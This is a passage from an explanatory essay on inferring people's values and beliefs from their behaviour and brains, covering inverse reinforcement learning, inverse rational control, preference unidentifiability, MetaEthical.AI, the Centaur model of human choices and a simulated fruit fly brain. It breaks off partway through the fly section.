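The woman's visits to her father are evidence about her values, whatever she feels when he opens the door. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such evidence by looking for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and finding the behaviour that earns the most reward.

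Most methods assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, and that they slip less when more is at stake:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

Here Q(a) is the total reward the person expects from action a, now and later, the sum runs over all available actions b, and τ measures how noisy their choices are. Suppose the woman visits her father on 22 of 30 free weekends and stays at home on the other eight. Q is then higher for visiting than for staying at home by τ × ln(22/8), or about 1.0τ.

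Economists and computer scientists developed this approach separately, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists have used it to estimate what Danish drivers want from their cars and to calculate how people would respond to taxes that Denmark has never imposed. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Both projects estimated the preferences of populations and did not need to be accurate about any individual driver.

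These methods usually assume that the person knows how the world works. Suppose the woman believes that nobody else checks on her father, when a neighbour does so every day. A researcher who assumed she knew about the neighbour would overestimate how much she wants to see her father, because part of her reason for going is a false belief about his safety. To avoid this error, the researcher has to infer her world-model and her reward function together.

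### Treating mistakes as rational

Inverse rational control, which the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow developed with Paul Schrater and others, infers an agent's beliefs and rewards from its choices. It assumes that the agent does what is best according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The researchers call such behaviour rational but not optimal.

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tested the idea on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable clue about whether any is inside. The animal has to press a button to check. If a piece of food is worth 1, a button press is worth −0.3 and a walk to the other box is worth −0.4. The animal understands how the task works but has some of the numbers wrong. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per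 time step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal thinks the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10.

If we ignore the lights, the animal's belief b that the box contains food changes at each step to

b′ = b(1 − 0.10) + (1 − b) × 0.20.

The actual chance of food follows the same equation with the correct numbers. Both start at zero right after the animal empties the box.

| Steps since emptying the box | Actual chance of food | Animal's belief |
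|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | 37% | 44% |
| 5 | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 67% | 65% |

The animal overestimates its chances at first, so it will tend to come back too early. An observer who assumed the animal knew the true chances might conclude that it hardly minds pressing the button.

To find out what the animal believes, researchers first define a family of candidate models. Each candidate is a list of numbers, θ, that includes how often the animal thinks food appears, how far it trusts the lights and how much it dislikes pressing the button. The researchers then work out the best behaviour for every candidate. Solving each one separately would take far too long for complicated tasks, so Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, trained a single pair of neural networks with θ as an extra input. They used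 a different θ in each training episode until the networks performed well for any candidate in the family.

Next, the researchers look for the candidate that makes the observed actions most likely. They can't see what the agent perceived or believed, so they sample many possible histories of perceptions and beliefs, and choose the θ that gives the highest average value of

Σ [ln O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + ln π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)].

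The first term measures how likely the agent was to perceive oₜ when the world was in state sₜ. The second measures how likely it was to take action aₜ given its belief bₜ. Small differences between candidates compound over many actions. If one candidate gives every observed action a probability of 0.50 and another gives it 0.45, then after 500 actions the first gives the observed behaviour a probability about 10²³ times higher.

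The best candidate also gives an estimate of what the agent believed at each moment. In the last step, researchers look for those beliefs in the agent's neural activity.

### What the method recovered

Wu and colleagues' method estimated the simulated animal's beliefs well from 5,000 time steps of behaviour, but with some errors. The inferred animal expected food to appear more often and last longer than the original did, but it also disliked pressing the button more. These errors largely cancelled out, and in simulation the inferred animal behaved much like the original.

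A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If food is worth 1, an animal that is 50% sure of food and loses 0.3 by pressing the button expects to gain 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. One that is 60% sure and loses 0.4 also expects to gain 0.2. We could tell them apart by watching what they do when both are certain of food, because the first would expect to gain 0.7 and the second 0.6. More varied data would help, and Wu and colleagues expected more data to reduce the errors.

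Kwon and colleagues used a harder task, in which an agent steers through a virtual landscape towards a "firefly" that blinks once and disappears. The moving ground shows the agent roughly how fast it is going, but there are no landmarks, so it has to keep track of where it is and how unsure it is of its position. Using data from 500 fireflies, with 5 to 15 time steps each, the method closely recovered the simulated agent's assumptions and subjective rewards.

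The simulated agents in these tests belonged to the family of candidates that the researchers were searching, an advantage that a study of a real animal would lack. In an earlier paper with the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) note that inferring a world-model and a reward function together is generally ill-posed and becomes solvable only when researchers restrict the possible models enough. They also caution that a good fit to a real animal wouldn't show that the animal belongs to the family.

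Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, trained an artificial neural network on a foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and then found how its units represented and updated those beliefs. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow tests whether the modelled thoughts and their neural representations change in parallel, which is stricter than testing for correlation at single moments. In the two-box task, for example, the decoded belief should drop to zero when the animal empties a box and then climb at the rate the model predicts.

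### Real animals, and goals that change

Related methods have inferred goals and decision rules from real behaviour, where the right answer isn't known. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* tested its method on people first. The researchers told some participants which of two objectives to use while balancing, and checked that the method could identify the objective from their movements. They then applied it to monkeys, which they couldn't instruct or question. This is a sensible way to validate the method, but the method could distinguish only the two objectives the researchers had thought of.

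Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, assume less. Their method requires no prior knowledge of an animal's internal mechanisms or environment, and they have applied it to rats weighing up evidence and to mice in changing surroundings. It produces a compact account of how an animal decides, made up of internal states and rules for moving between them and choosing actions, but it does not produce a reward function.

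Animals also don't pursue one goal all day, so several recent methods let the reward function vary over time. DIRL lets it change smoothly. HIQL lets the animal jump between a few fixed goals, but the chance of a jump depends only on the current goal, so the method can't represent a mouse that gradually loses patience. SWIRL adds a short memory, but extending it takes far more computation.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace this short memory with a small neural network that summarises everything the animal has done so far. At each step, the network estimates how likely each goal is, and the method then updates the estimate using the animal's next move. Suppose the network estimates that a mouse is equally likely to be seeking water or heading home. If the mouse then makes a move that water-seeking mice make with probability 0.8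 and home-going mice make with probability 0.2, the chance that it is seeking water rises to 80%.

Sheng and colleagues applied this to ten thirsty mice that had explored a dark maze for seven hours, where they could get water at most once every 90 seconds. The researchers chose to look for three goals, partly because adding a fourth improved the predictions little. The method found the goals without any labels, and the researchers interpreted them as seeking water, going home and exploring. It also did better than SWIRL at predicting moves it had not been trained on. But the researchers gave the method a correct map of the maze instead of inferring what the mice believed about it.

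Letting goals change makes the method more realistic but also makes it easier to explain behaviour wrongly. If the woman cancels a visit, her goal may have switched from caring for her father to resting. Or she may have learned that her brother is going instead, in which case only her beliefs have changed. A method that allowed both kinds of change would need much more evidence to tell which had happened.

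### Three agents that behave alike

Better methods and more data can't remove the ambiguity completely. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves this by splitting an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes.

Suppose R gives the woman a reward of 1 for staying close to her father and −1 for being away from him. These three accounts of her make the same predictions:

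| Account | Reward function | Planner | Job in another city | Free weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | R | Chooses the highest reward | Declines | Visits |
| Anti-rational | −R | Chooses the lowest reward | Declines | Visits |
| Habit | Always 0 | Ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule | Declines | Visits |

More observations wouldn't help us tell these accounts apart. In any situation, the option with the highest R is also the one with the lowest −R, so the first two accounts always predict the same choice. The fixed rule in the third account can list whatever she would do in every situation, including ones she never meets. By the same reasoning, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

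The obvious response is to choose the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let π be everything the woman would do in every situation. Any correct account of her is enough to work out π, so only a few extra lines of code are needed to get from the account to π:

K(π) ≤ K(any correct account) + c

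To turn π into the habit account, we only have to add an instruction to ignore rewards:

K(habit) ≤ K(π) + c

The habit account is therefore at most 2c longer than the simplest correct account. The anti-rational account is only two minus signs longer than the rational one, so simplicity can't distinguish between them either.

In an even stranger account, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. This account is also nearly as simple as possible, and it implies that she never makes a mistake, so if she misses her train, she wanted to miss it.

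Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the account we would consider reasonable is much more complex than these, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rest of the argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the reasonable account is very short, though such a language would have the answer built into it.

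*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories in physics always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter much which one we use. With preferences it matters a great deal, because someone who wanted to help the woman would try to keep her near her father if they accepted the first account, and to get her away from him if they accepted the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless, because people often agree about each other's motives and so must already share some of these assumptions.

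Inverse rational control makes the strong assumption that the agent does what is best given its own beliefs and rewards. This rules out both the anti-rational account and the pure-habit account, but it also means the method misattributes real habits to beliefs or rewards. If the woman checks her work email every evening only because she always has, the method will infer that she enjoys it or expects something urgent.

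### Beliefs about situations nobody has observed

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an agent's behaviour may not reveal enough of its world-model to predict what it would do in a new environment, even if we assume the agent is rational and know exactly what it is trying to achieve. They wrote about AI systems, but the result applies to any agent that chooses the best action according to a causal model of the world.

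In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works in ordinary patients. Among the two in five patients who naturally have good blood pressure, treatment A always works and treatment B works half the time. Among the rest, each treatment works a third of the time. Suppose everyone then starts taking another drug that gives them good blood pressure. Which treatment will the system prefer?

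We can't tell. Nothing has changed for the patients who already had good blood pressure, and they add 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment A's overall advantage. But the system has never seen the other patients when their blood pressure was good. It might believe that A would now cure all of them and B none, or the reverse, or anything in between, so they could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The system could therefore believe that A's overall advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

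Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour is enough to predict an agent's choices in a new situation if it is close enough to situations the agent has already experienced. For example, if a share q of patients already had good blood pressure and the success rates in that group stayed the same, we could be sure that the system would prefer A whenever 0.5q > 1 − q, or q is more than two-thirds.

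The woman's decisions are often not like that. She has made all her choices while the hospital near her father was open, so they may reveal very little about what she thinks would happen if it closed.

### Would looking inside the brain break the tie?

A natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that their three agents behave alike but must work differently inside. This is partly right, and most convincing for the habit account. A brain can't store a separate rule for every situation a person might face. If recordings showed the woman's brain representing the outcomes of a choice she had never faced and using them to decide, we could reject the idea that she was following a fixed rule.

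In practice, too, neural data have revealed something that movements alone could not. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* describes an experiment in which subjects moved a cursor using their brain activity. The cursor sometimes went the wrong way because the subject's internal model of how the cursor worked was wrong, although the activity was consistently correct according to that model. The researchers could not have found this from the cursor's path, which would have limited their estimate of the intended movement to a scaled and rotated version of the actual one. Knowing exactly how brain activity moved the cursor, because they had designed that link, helped them greatly, but nobody has such knowledge of how brain activity leads to a decision about a job.

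Researchers could also use neural data to separate beliefs from rewards. In the two-box task, if a recording showed that the animal was 50% sure of food, they could conclude that pressing the button reduced its reward by 0.3, not 0.4. However, a decoder trained on beliefs inferred from behaviour would reproduce any errors in those inferences. Researchers would do better to train the decoder on a separate task in which they tell the subject the odds, and then test whether it still works when the subject has to estimate them.

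The anti-rational account is harder to eliminate. Suppose one group of the woman's neurons fires at a rate of 10 for staying and 4 for leaving, and a later stage selects the option with the higher rate. We would naturally say that the neurons represent how good each option is, but we could also say that they represent how bad each option is and that her brain selects the worst. Both descriptions fit the same activity, so recording more of these neurons wouldn't help us choose between them.

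It seems reasonable to assume that people usually want what their brains select, but this assumption is least reliable when wanting and liking differ. A rule that equates selection with value would imply that the shock rod was good for Berridge's rats. We could correct the rule using signs of pleasure or the person's own statements, but we would then be assuming that those are better guides to what someone wants.

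So combining neural data with inverse reinforcement learning looks promising for inferring what someone believes and how they decide, but less promising for distinguishing their values from their mistakes. The approach is also underdeveloped. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of research on movement, notes that scientists have worked much more on modelling the dynamics of recorded neural activity than on finding the goals those dynamics serve. Dopamine recordings might supply some of the missing information about rewards, but the ambiguity described earlier would remain.

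### Starting from a complete model of the brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is an attempt to say what the right answer would be if data were no obstacle. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces it as a goal for an AI system, and assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. Nobody has such a model of even one human brain, but assuming one lets Ku ask which facts about a person's brain determine what that person values.

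Ku's first step is to find the decision algorithm that the brain implements. A decision algorithm has beliefs with degrees of confidence, and preferences about outcomes. It also has higher-order preferences, which concern what to value or how to decide. To count as implementing an algorithm, the brain has to match it causally. If f translates brain states into states of the algorithm, then

f(next brain state) = next algorithm state.

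We should get the same result whether we let the brain run for a moment and then translate, or translate first and then run the algorithm.

Many algorithms might pass this test, so *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists further criteria. The best algorithm gives a compressed description of how the brain's states change, has coherent beliefs, chooses suitable means to its ends, and explains as much of the brain as possible. These criteria include the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann called for. An anti-rational algorithm does badly because it always chooses the worst means to its ends, and a long list of habits would probably be a poorly compressed description of the brain. The outline doesn't make clear how to weigh the criteria against each other. One algorithm might describe the woman as more coherent, while another explains more of what her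 brain does.

The second step is to use the person's higher-order preferences to work out what they would value if they made better decisions by their own standards. Ku originally planned to extract these standards and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for that. The current proposal is to simulate all the ways the person might continue from their present state and combine the values of the resulting versions. A version gets more weight if it better satisfies the person's own standards, is more likely, and is still the same person. A similar procedure would then combine the values of different people.

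A commenter on the outline asked how to distinguish a distortion of someone's values from the values themselves, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. This would help decide whether the woman's fear of a new city counts among her values. If one of her own standards is not to make decisions out of fear, Ku's method would discount the fear's influence. Otherwise, the fear might count.

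The answer works only if her standards are definite enough to settle the matter. Another critic argued that people's deeper norms fall far short of determining their moral views, and that competition for status determines much of the rest. Ku agreed that status affects what people believe about morality but replied that the method follows only changes that come from correct reasoning. That would remove the influence of status, but it wouldn't help if the woman's standards supported two opposite conclusions equally well.

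The outline also had a more technical gap, because its method for combining people's values ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another. A commenter asked how the method would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku accepted that the rankings would have to cover gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes.

### Are values in the brain or in our model of the person?

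In the discussion of Ku's 2021 talk, one commenter questioned whether researchers should try to read preferences from the brain at all. The commenter suggested inferring them from every kind of data about people and settling for predictions at the scale of ordinary human life. On this view, preferences are part of a model we use to make sense of a person, and they may not exist as separate objects in the brain that a scan could find.

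Ku replied that a practical version of the method could use other data and approximations, but that an AI system would still need an accurate idea of what it was approximating. For example, we can estimate a room's temperature from what people are wearing, but we need to know what temperature is to judge the estimate. Ku also thinks that beliefs and preferences are real, because a physical state counts as a preference when it plays the right role in a brain.

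The commenter answered that people's desires depend on what their brains are connected to, just as a thermostat's purpose depends on what it is connected to. A metal spring inside the thermostat bends and closes a switch, but we can't tell what the thermostat is for until we know whether the switch turns on a heater or an air conditioner. Ku responded that people can refer to things outside themselves because they reason about the causes of what they perceive. The woman's idea of her father is partly an idea of whoever has been causing certain sights and sounds since her childhood, and that idea is in her brain.

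This seems a good answer to the thermostat example, especially since Ku's method also uses a model of the outside world. The commenter's last point is harder to answer. A being that knew the position of every particle in the woman's brain could predict her movements without thinking that she wanted anything. If we claim that it should describe her in terms of beliefs and values because that explains her better, we have to say for whom the explanation is better. The commenter would tell such a being to "model me according to my own standards".

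For now, the commenter has the better practical advice. We would almost certainly learn more about what the woman cares about from ten years of her messages to her brother than from any recording we could make of her brain. But those messages will sometimes conflict with each other and with what she does, and we would need something like Ku's account to decide which to believe.

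## Predicting people's choices without looking at the brain

If ten years of messages would reveal more about the woman than a recording of her brain, researchers might do better to skip the brain. They could train a model on records of what people say and choose, then use it to predict what a particular person would do next. Language models have made this much easier because they can learn from almost any record that can be put into words.

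### Centaur

The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and any feedback. Centaur learned to predict each choice from everything that came before it in the transcript.

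The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, then on experiments that were missing from the training data. They scored it by the probability it had given to what each person actually did. These are the typical (geometric mean) probabilities, converted from the logarithms in the paper:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
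|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice between three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. However, Centaur's developers gave each specialised model a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adjust to a new person as their choices built up in the transcript. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit such models to each person separately. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) also criticises the narrow range of cognitive models in the comparison.

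Binz and colleagues then tested whether training on choices had made Centaur's internal activity better at predicting brain activity. They used fMRI data from 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a learning task, and fitted a regression to predict activity in each person's brain regions from the model's activity. Centaur's predictions were better than Llama's. For five other people who read sentences in a scanner, the improvement was tiny and appeared only when the team pooled all the model's layers.

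The first result is interesting because Centaur had never been trained on brain data. But as with the models of vision, a better fit does not show that Centaur and the brain work the same way.

### Following the task or continuing the pattern?

People's choices in an experiment often follow patterns that have little to do with the task. For example, someone who has pressed the left key five times may well press it again. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models came from such patterns. On some tasks, Centaur could beat those models without any description of the task. On others, it did worse than the specialised models when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

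In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks that it predicts especially well. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J, Centaur kept predicting what the human participants had done, and still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the list of past choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions, though it predicted better with the original text in every case.

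The test with the letter J seems less damaging to Centaur than it sounds. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and in the rest of the transcript the participant was plainly not pressing J every time, so a sensible human reader would also have ignored the instruction.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on 27 experiments. They used eight smaller models trained on the same data, not Centaur itself, and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived when they removed part of the transcript:

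R = (ln k − L_changed) / (ln k − L_full)

Here k is the number of options and L is the average of −ln(probability given to the person's choice), so a lower L is better. With two options, guessing gives an L of 0.69. If L is 0.45 with the full transcript and 0.49 with the changed one, R is about 0.84.

That was also the average R when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions. When they kept the layout of each trial but replaced its contents with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to −0.12. With only the past choices, it was −0.26. These models therefore depend on what participants saw and were told. But the size of the drop may be misleading, because a model that merely lacked information should perform at chance, with an R of zero. The negative values suggest that the altered transcripts also disrupted the models' predictions.

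A model can also predict people well yet behave quite unlike them. In a game where one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through, a model that always predicts "same as last time" will be right about most of a person's choices. But if it plays the game itself, it will never switch machines, even after the swap. Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game, feeding its own choices back to it, and in some runs it never switched. In another task, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in that task and explored to a similar degree. The two teams used different measures, so both results could be right.

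Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven, and would give reaction times of one millisecond if prompted to. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues object that even a model without these faults might explain nothing. A model can match people's behaviour through a different mechanism, just as an analogue clock and a digital clock can show the same time with almost nothing in common inside.

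Centaur's developers have not published a point-by-point reply. Hughes reports that they did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study before publication. Whalen quotes Binz as saying, around the time Centaur came out, that other researchers needed to validate it.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on Centaur, come closest to a reply in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. They accept that Centaur diverges from people in places but argue that it can still help researchers find theories about people. Their AI agents started with two theories of how people choose between products, designed experiments to tell the theories apart, and used Centaur in place of human participants. After each round, the agents rewrote the theory that had done worse. After 25 rounds, the team tested the final two theories on ten experiments with real people.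 The better one's predictions of how often people would choose a given product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for the better of the two starting theories.

Jagadish and colleagues explain that Centaur only had to be right about the differences between the theories, and did not have to imitate people exactly. This is a good defence of Centaur as a research tool, but it doesn't address Bowers's complaint that Centaur itself is not an explanation. The task also avoided some of Centaur's known weaknesses, since participants got no feedback and each trial was independent of the last.

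### Simulating a named person

Centaur can adapt to someone during a session, but its training data, Psych-101, contain little information about what makes that person different from others. Oh and Gobet point out that no participant in Psych-101 appears in more than one experiment. The same is true of Psych-201, a newer collection with 208,021 participants. A model trained on either dataset cannot learn whether someone who is cautious with slot machines is also cautious about moving to another city.

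In 2024, Park and colleagues tried to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81% of the time. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported that the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves.

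This is impressive for a two-hour interview, but the ratio overstates how closely the simulations match the individual. Models given only people's demographic details scored 71% by the same measure, meaning they matched about 58% of answers. The interviews closed roughly half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

A perfect model of a person should predict their answers better than their own earlier answers do, so people's consistency isn't an upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" nine times out of ten, depending on their mood. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

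In 2025, Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins predicted people's answers correctly about 72% of the time on questions that weren't used to build them, while people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time when asked again. A follow-up by many of the same researchers tested the twins in 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and the matching person's averaged only about 0.2.

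These results can both be true because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 70 people out of 100 support a policy, a model that predicts support for everyone will be 70% accurate, even though it uses no information about individuals. Correlation measures whether the model's predictions distinguish supporters from the others, which is much closer to what we want to know about the woman.

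Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used Psych-201 to test a simpler way to personalise a model. They added facts about each participant to the transcript, such as age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. The effect on predictions was close to zero, ranging from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. The models could already use the participant's earlier choices in the session, so these facts may have added little new information. The same study found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. This could be a problem for digital twins, because most researchers build them from assistants.

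### Mechanisms that a person can read

Other researchers want models small enough to understand. In 2025, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. The networks had only one to four units, but they often did better than standard cognitive models and about as well as much larger networks.

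A network with one unit stores a single number between choices. Researchers can plot how that number changes after each combination of choice and reward, and the plot shows everything the network has learned about how the person learns. Suppose the number is 0.5 and stands for how good a slot machine seems. If it rises to 0.65 after a win and falls to 0.45 after a loss, the person is learning three times as much from wins as from losses. The researchers found patterns that standard models leave out, such as learning rates that change with the current state.

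Castro and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write theories as short computer programs. Their system fits each program to the choices of people, rats or fruit flies, tests how well the program predicts other choices, and gives the best programs back to the language model to improve. The resulting programs are readable by people and predicted behaviour better than the best models scientists had written by hand.

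The original Centaur study gives an example of what researchers can learn about one person with such a model. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. With help from another language model and Centaur's predictions, the team found that people seemed to mix two rules. One counts the good ratings, and the other gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so that the most reliable expert decides. For each participant, the team fitted a number σ between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the second rule.

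Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable like product B. A scores 1 under both rules, while B scores 2 under the first and 0.375 under the second. B's combined score is therefore 2 − 1.625σ, so a person with σ above about 0.62 will tend to choose A. This simple model fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

We can't assume that σ is a fact about how someone's mind works. In Jagadish's study, the best theory found with Centaur and two theories found by running the same process on people had similar errors on the human experiments, even though they describe different mechanisms. A readable model is one possible explanation, and we still need other evidence to choose between it and its rivals.

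These models also need dozens or hundreds of choices of the same kind, as the juice experiments did, but the woman has only once turned down a job to stay near her father.

### What a diary leaves out

Suppose the woman had kept a diary for years, and someone trained a language model on it. Zanichelli and colleagues use this example to explain the difference between a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, and an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. The model could learn to write in her style and express her opinions. If we asked it about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would most likely make up an answer. An emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory, or report that it wasn't there.

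Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this to an information bottleneck. People with many different brains could have written the same diary, so we can't determine from the diary which brain she has. The same kind of ambiguity prevents us from inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour, but here it also applies to everything else in her head.

Like a decoder trained on self-reports, the diary model would learn her mistakes about herself. If she wrote that she stayed for her father when she actually stayed because she was afraid of moving, the model would reproduce her explanation.

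### When prediction is enough

Many people who want a model of someone don't need to know what is in that person's brain. A doctor treating an unconscious patient, for example, wants to know which treatment the patient would choose. A model that reliably predicted this would be useful even if it worked nothing like the patient's mind. The information bottleneck also matters less here, because specifying someone's preference about a treatment takes far less information than specifying their whole brain.

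Choices are harder to predict when the person has never expressed a relevant preference. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx argues that we can often infer such preferences from the person's other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because people value their health and scorpions threaten it.

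Standard inverse reinforcement learning can miss this structure. If a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccine, it might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx would instead calculate the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum covers every other outcome x that o might affect. For each x, the impact simplifies to

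[V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)].

The probabilities come from the person's own world-model. Suppose the woman has never said anything about the hospital near her father, but we know she wants him to get timely treatment if he collapses. We set the value of timely treatment at 100 and the value of the alternative at 0. If she thinks he has a 90% chance of timely treatment with the hospital open and a 60% chance with it closed, keeping it open is worth 100 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 30 to her on that account alone. If she wrongly believes that the hospital no longer takes emergencies, both probabilities are 60% and keeping it open is worth nothing to her on that account.

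This seems the most promising way to get beyond a diary, because it could cover events that nobody has lived through. De Font-Reaulx notes that statistics about other people work well for recommending music but are less reliable when a decision depends on someone's personal circumstances, or when nothing similar has happened before. But his method needs the woman's beliefs as well as her values, and behaviour may not reveal them. It also has to start from what she values for its own sake, which she may not be able to list. And he relies on neuroscience that describes people as calculating expected value on a common scale, a description that Hayden and Niv dispute.

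De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about values that depend on false beliefs. If someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless, should an AI system help them do it? The woman's visits to her father could raise a similar question if she makes some of them only because she doesn't know that a neighbour checks on him every day. A model that included her reasons, rather than only predicting her visits, would show which belief to correct. Someone could then tell her about the neighbour and ask how often she still wanted to go.

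## The simulated fruit fly and the route to human brain emulation

Unlike a model of the woman's diary, an emulation of her brain could retrieve memories she never wrote down. Nobody has fully emulated any animal's brain, but researchers have turned a nearly complete map of a fruit fly's brain into a computer model. This model is a good test of how much one can learn about an animal from its wiring.

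### From slices to a running model

To make the map, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope, as Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two, so people have to correct these errors. This proofreading took 33 person-years for FlyWire, a map of a female fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

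The map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how the neurons behave. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, filled this gap by treating every neuron as the same simple device. Its voltage drifts back towards −52 millivolts when nothing is happening. Input from other neurons raises or lowers the voltage, and if it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike and resets. The equations are:

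dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage, V_rest is −52 millivolts, g is the input still acting on the neuron, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When a neuron spikes, it changes g in every neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. The change is positive if the spiking neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them.

Suppose one neuron excites another through 100 synapses. A single spike raises the second neuron's voltage by at most about 4.3 millivolts, less than the 7 it needs to fire. If another spike follows 5 milliseconds later, the two together make the second neuron fire.

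The team adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that a strong sugar signal would make one feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Everything else came from the map, from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases, or from earlier research.

### Checking the model against real flies

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis to eat. In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. This proves little by itself, because the team had tuned the model to produce this response. But when they shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 using the real map.

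The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

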